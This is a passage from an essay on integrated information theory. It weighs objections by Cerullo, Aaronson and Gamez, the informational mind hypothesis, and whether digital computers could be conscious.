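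Tononi accepts the premise. According to Cerullo, he holds that input and output alone cannot determine whether a system is conscious, and that a feedforward program performing the same computations as a brain would not be conscious. A supporter can add that researchers don't have to start with unfolded networks. They can first test the theory on healthy people, whose reports everyone trusts, and then extend it to cases where reports are unavailable or unreliable, much as Tononi and Koch propose for infants and animals.

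That reply is fair for human brains. They don't come in unfolded versions, so the argument doesn't stop anyone from looking for correlations within them. Extending those correlations to machines is a problem, because human brains have feedback, a high capacity for integration, living neurons and much else together. A correlation found in them doesn't show which of these features would matter in a machine that has only some of them. Recording the inner units can show which of two networks has feedback, but it doesn't show whether either one has experiences.

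Cerullo makes a related point with a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind, in which tiny machines replace a person's neurons one by one. Each machine sends and receives the same signals as the neuron it replaces, but a distant computer running a feedforward program calculates what to send. By the end, Φ is zero and the person still behaves as before. If consciousness requires nonzero Φ, then either it vanished when one particular neuron was replaced, which seems absurd, or it faded while the person kept insisting that nothing had changed.

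The theory's supporters would have to accept one of these, and they might not mind an abrupt change, since the theory already predicts a sudden split between the hemispheres. The thought experiment also assumes that a person whose experience was fading would notice. If noticing depends on the same processes that produce behaviour, it would stay the same as behaviour does, and the person would not notice the fading. So I would not call this a refutation.

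### High Φ in simple systems

Aaronson objects that systems hardly anyone would call conscious can have a large Φ. His matrix example performs much the same function as the error-correcting codes in a DVD player, yet with enough elements its Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. He concludes that a large Φ cannot be sufficient for consciousness, even if it is necessary.

Aaronson recounts in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi agreed such networks would be conscious and added that an even simpler system, a flat square grid of XOR gates, would be too. The Φ of an n × n grid is n bits, so a large enough grid would be more conscious than any person. A single row of gates would not be, because its Φ stays small however long the row is.

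Tononi's main defence is that common sense has often been wrong, for instance about the Sun circling the Earth. Aaronson replies that if a new theory of heat implied that boiling water is colder than ice, we would reject the theory, because such examples are part of what we mean by "hot" and "cold". In the same way, he argues, we understand the word "conscious" before we have any theory of it, through clear examples such as people, who are conscious, and rocks, which aren't. A theory can surprise us about unusual cases, such as fetuses and coma patients.

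Tononi also appeals to facts that the theory explains, such as the cerebellum's lack of consciousness. Aaronson finds this inconsistent. There is no report from the cerebellum itself, and it might have its own experience that the rest of the brain cannot access. If theories must still accept that the cerebellum is unconscious, he argues, they must also accept that the grid is unconscious.

Tononi's other argument is based on the experience of looking at a blank wall. The viewer sees a space full of positions, distances and directions, and Tononi thinks that a grid of elements creates this experience of space. Aaronson answers that a rope also looks like an ordered series of positions, but according to the theory a row of gates has no experience.

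Aaronson has the stronger argument about the cerebellum, since defenders of a theory can't count intuitions as evidence only when they support it. The thermometer argument is less decisive. Scientists have revised what counts as a clear case before, but they did so because a theory had succeeded elsewhere, and the human evidence for Φ is not yet strong enough to justify such a revision. The 2025 formula doesn't settle the dispute over the grid of gates. A perfectly reliable grid now scores zero, like every deterministic network, but a slightly unreliable one can still score above zero.

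Tononi infers from the photodiode thought experiment that consciousness comes from ruling out alternatives. Cerullo doesn't share this intuition and finds no further argument for it. Brains do distinguish a great many states, but any organ that represents the world would be expected to do so, conscious or not. He adds that even if the intuition is right, it makes integrated information necessary for consciousness but not sufficient.

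### Adding a picture of the world

Aleksander and Morton's "informational mind hypothesis", from a 2012 book, proposes that consciousness requires more than integration. According to Gamez's review, the hypothesis requires a system's states to be numerous and integrated, to represent the world, and to have been acquired by iconic learning. In iconic learning, a network copies patterns from its input into the states of its own neurons, as the layers trained on portraits did.

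The representation has to be what Aleksander and Morton call a depiction. The brain handles colour, shape and movement in separate areas, and something must combine these into one object at one place. They suggest that information about the body's own movements does this. When the eyes turn, the image shifts, and a system that compensates for the shift can represent a world that stays still.

This excludes the stone and presumably the XOR grid, since neither depicts anything. It also explains why dreams and hallucinations consist of familiar colours and sounds. Φ does not explain this, and Gamez notes that it gives no reason why experience should be tied to the senses.

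Gamez had already tried to measure depiction in the robot's network. He made 20% of the neurons in the visual layer fire at random and calculated how much information each inner neuron carried about them, then did the same for a layer that controls movement. He took the lower of the two results as the neuron's degree of depiction. Only neurons in the two layers linking vision to movement scored above zero on both. They typically belonged to complexes with a Φ of 75 to 93, so they might meet a requirement for high integration, but not a requirement to belong to the main complex.

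The role of learning is the weak point. Suppose that one system learns a series of states from its surroundings and an engineer then makes an exact copy. If both run without input, they go through the same states, and it would be odd to call only the first one conscious, even though the copy has never learned anything. Gamez takes this as support for Tononi's view that consciousness depends on the structure of a state rather than its history.

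### Whether information depends on an observer

Integrated information theory describes Φ as intrinsic, a property that a system has for itself, whether or not anyone measures it. Gamez denies in *Information Theories of Consciousness* that information can be intrinsic. His example is a list of 24 voltages from a computer's memory. If one reads every voltage above 0.75 as 1 and the rest as 0, splits the digits into groups of eight and applies the standard code for letters, the memory contains the word "red". With a threshold of 0.55, groups of six and a different code, the same voltages spell "blue".

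Gamez calls such a set of choices an interface and argues that there is no information without one. Since there are unlimited interfaces, one could design an interface that finds any pattern in a conscious brain and another that finds the same pattern in an unconscious one, so the pattern can't be what distinguishes them. Changing the interface also doesn't affect what the computer does next, so information as such has no influence on behaviour, including what people report.

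Part of this does not apply to Φ, because Φ does not depend on a code as the words "red" and "blue" do. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 for an element leaves Φ unchanged, because Φ depends only on which states lead to which. An interface designed to extract a chosen text from any object would usually not preserve these transitions.

The choice of threshold is a more serious problem, because whether a voltage of 0.7 counts as 0 or 1 can change which states lead to which. Choosing between single neurons and groups of them can have the same effect. Under the theory, the right description is the one that gives the highest value. In principle, this rule removes the observer's choice, but applying it to a brain would require comparing every permitted description. Until someone does that, each published value depends on a description that a person chose.

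Gamez suggests that supporters could drop the claim that consciousness is identical to integrated information and still use Φ to find patterns of neural firing that go with consciousness. Their claim would then be about neurons, and the existing experiments would count as evidence for it.

### Conventional computers

Tononi and Koch conclude that digital computers "would experience next to nothing", even if they behaved exactly like people or ran a faithful simulation of a human brain. Their theory applies to a machine's physical parts and how they affect one another, not to the program it runs. A simulated neuron is a set of numbers in memory, which a processor reads and updates a few at a time. Two simulated neurons may be closely connected in the model while the circuits that store them have no direct effect on each other. According to Cerullo, Tononi and Koch expect consciousness in an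 electronic device whose physical connections resemble the brain's.

By this standard, Gamez's Φ of 103 measures the robot's simulated network, not the two computers that ran it. He recognised this limitation and suggested repeating the analysis at other levels, such as memory addresses.

Supporters of other theories disagree about whether computers could be conscious. In the debate that Mudrik and colleagues document, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene describes consciousness as a type of information processing that machines could in principle carry out. According to the entry for integrated information theory, an experience is a structure of causes and effects, not a computation.

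Tononi and Koch also write that nobody can determine Φ precisely for a realistic system, so their conclusion about computers has to rest on general features of the circuits and not on a calculated value. That conclusion is also awkward given the grid of XOR gates, because under the theory a large enough grid would have experience while a machine that simulates an entire brain would not.

An experiment to settle whether the material or the pattern matters for consciousness would have to change one and keep the other constant. Replacing a person's neurons with silicon would do this, but Gamez points out that researchers could then no longer trust the person's reports, which are their only measure of consciousness. He describes the alternative of waiting for a brain in which the same pattern moves by itself from the neurons to another material, such as the glial cells that surround and support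 them, but there is no reason to think this ever happens.
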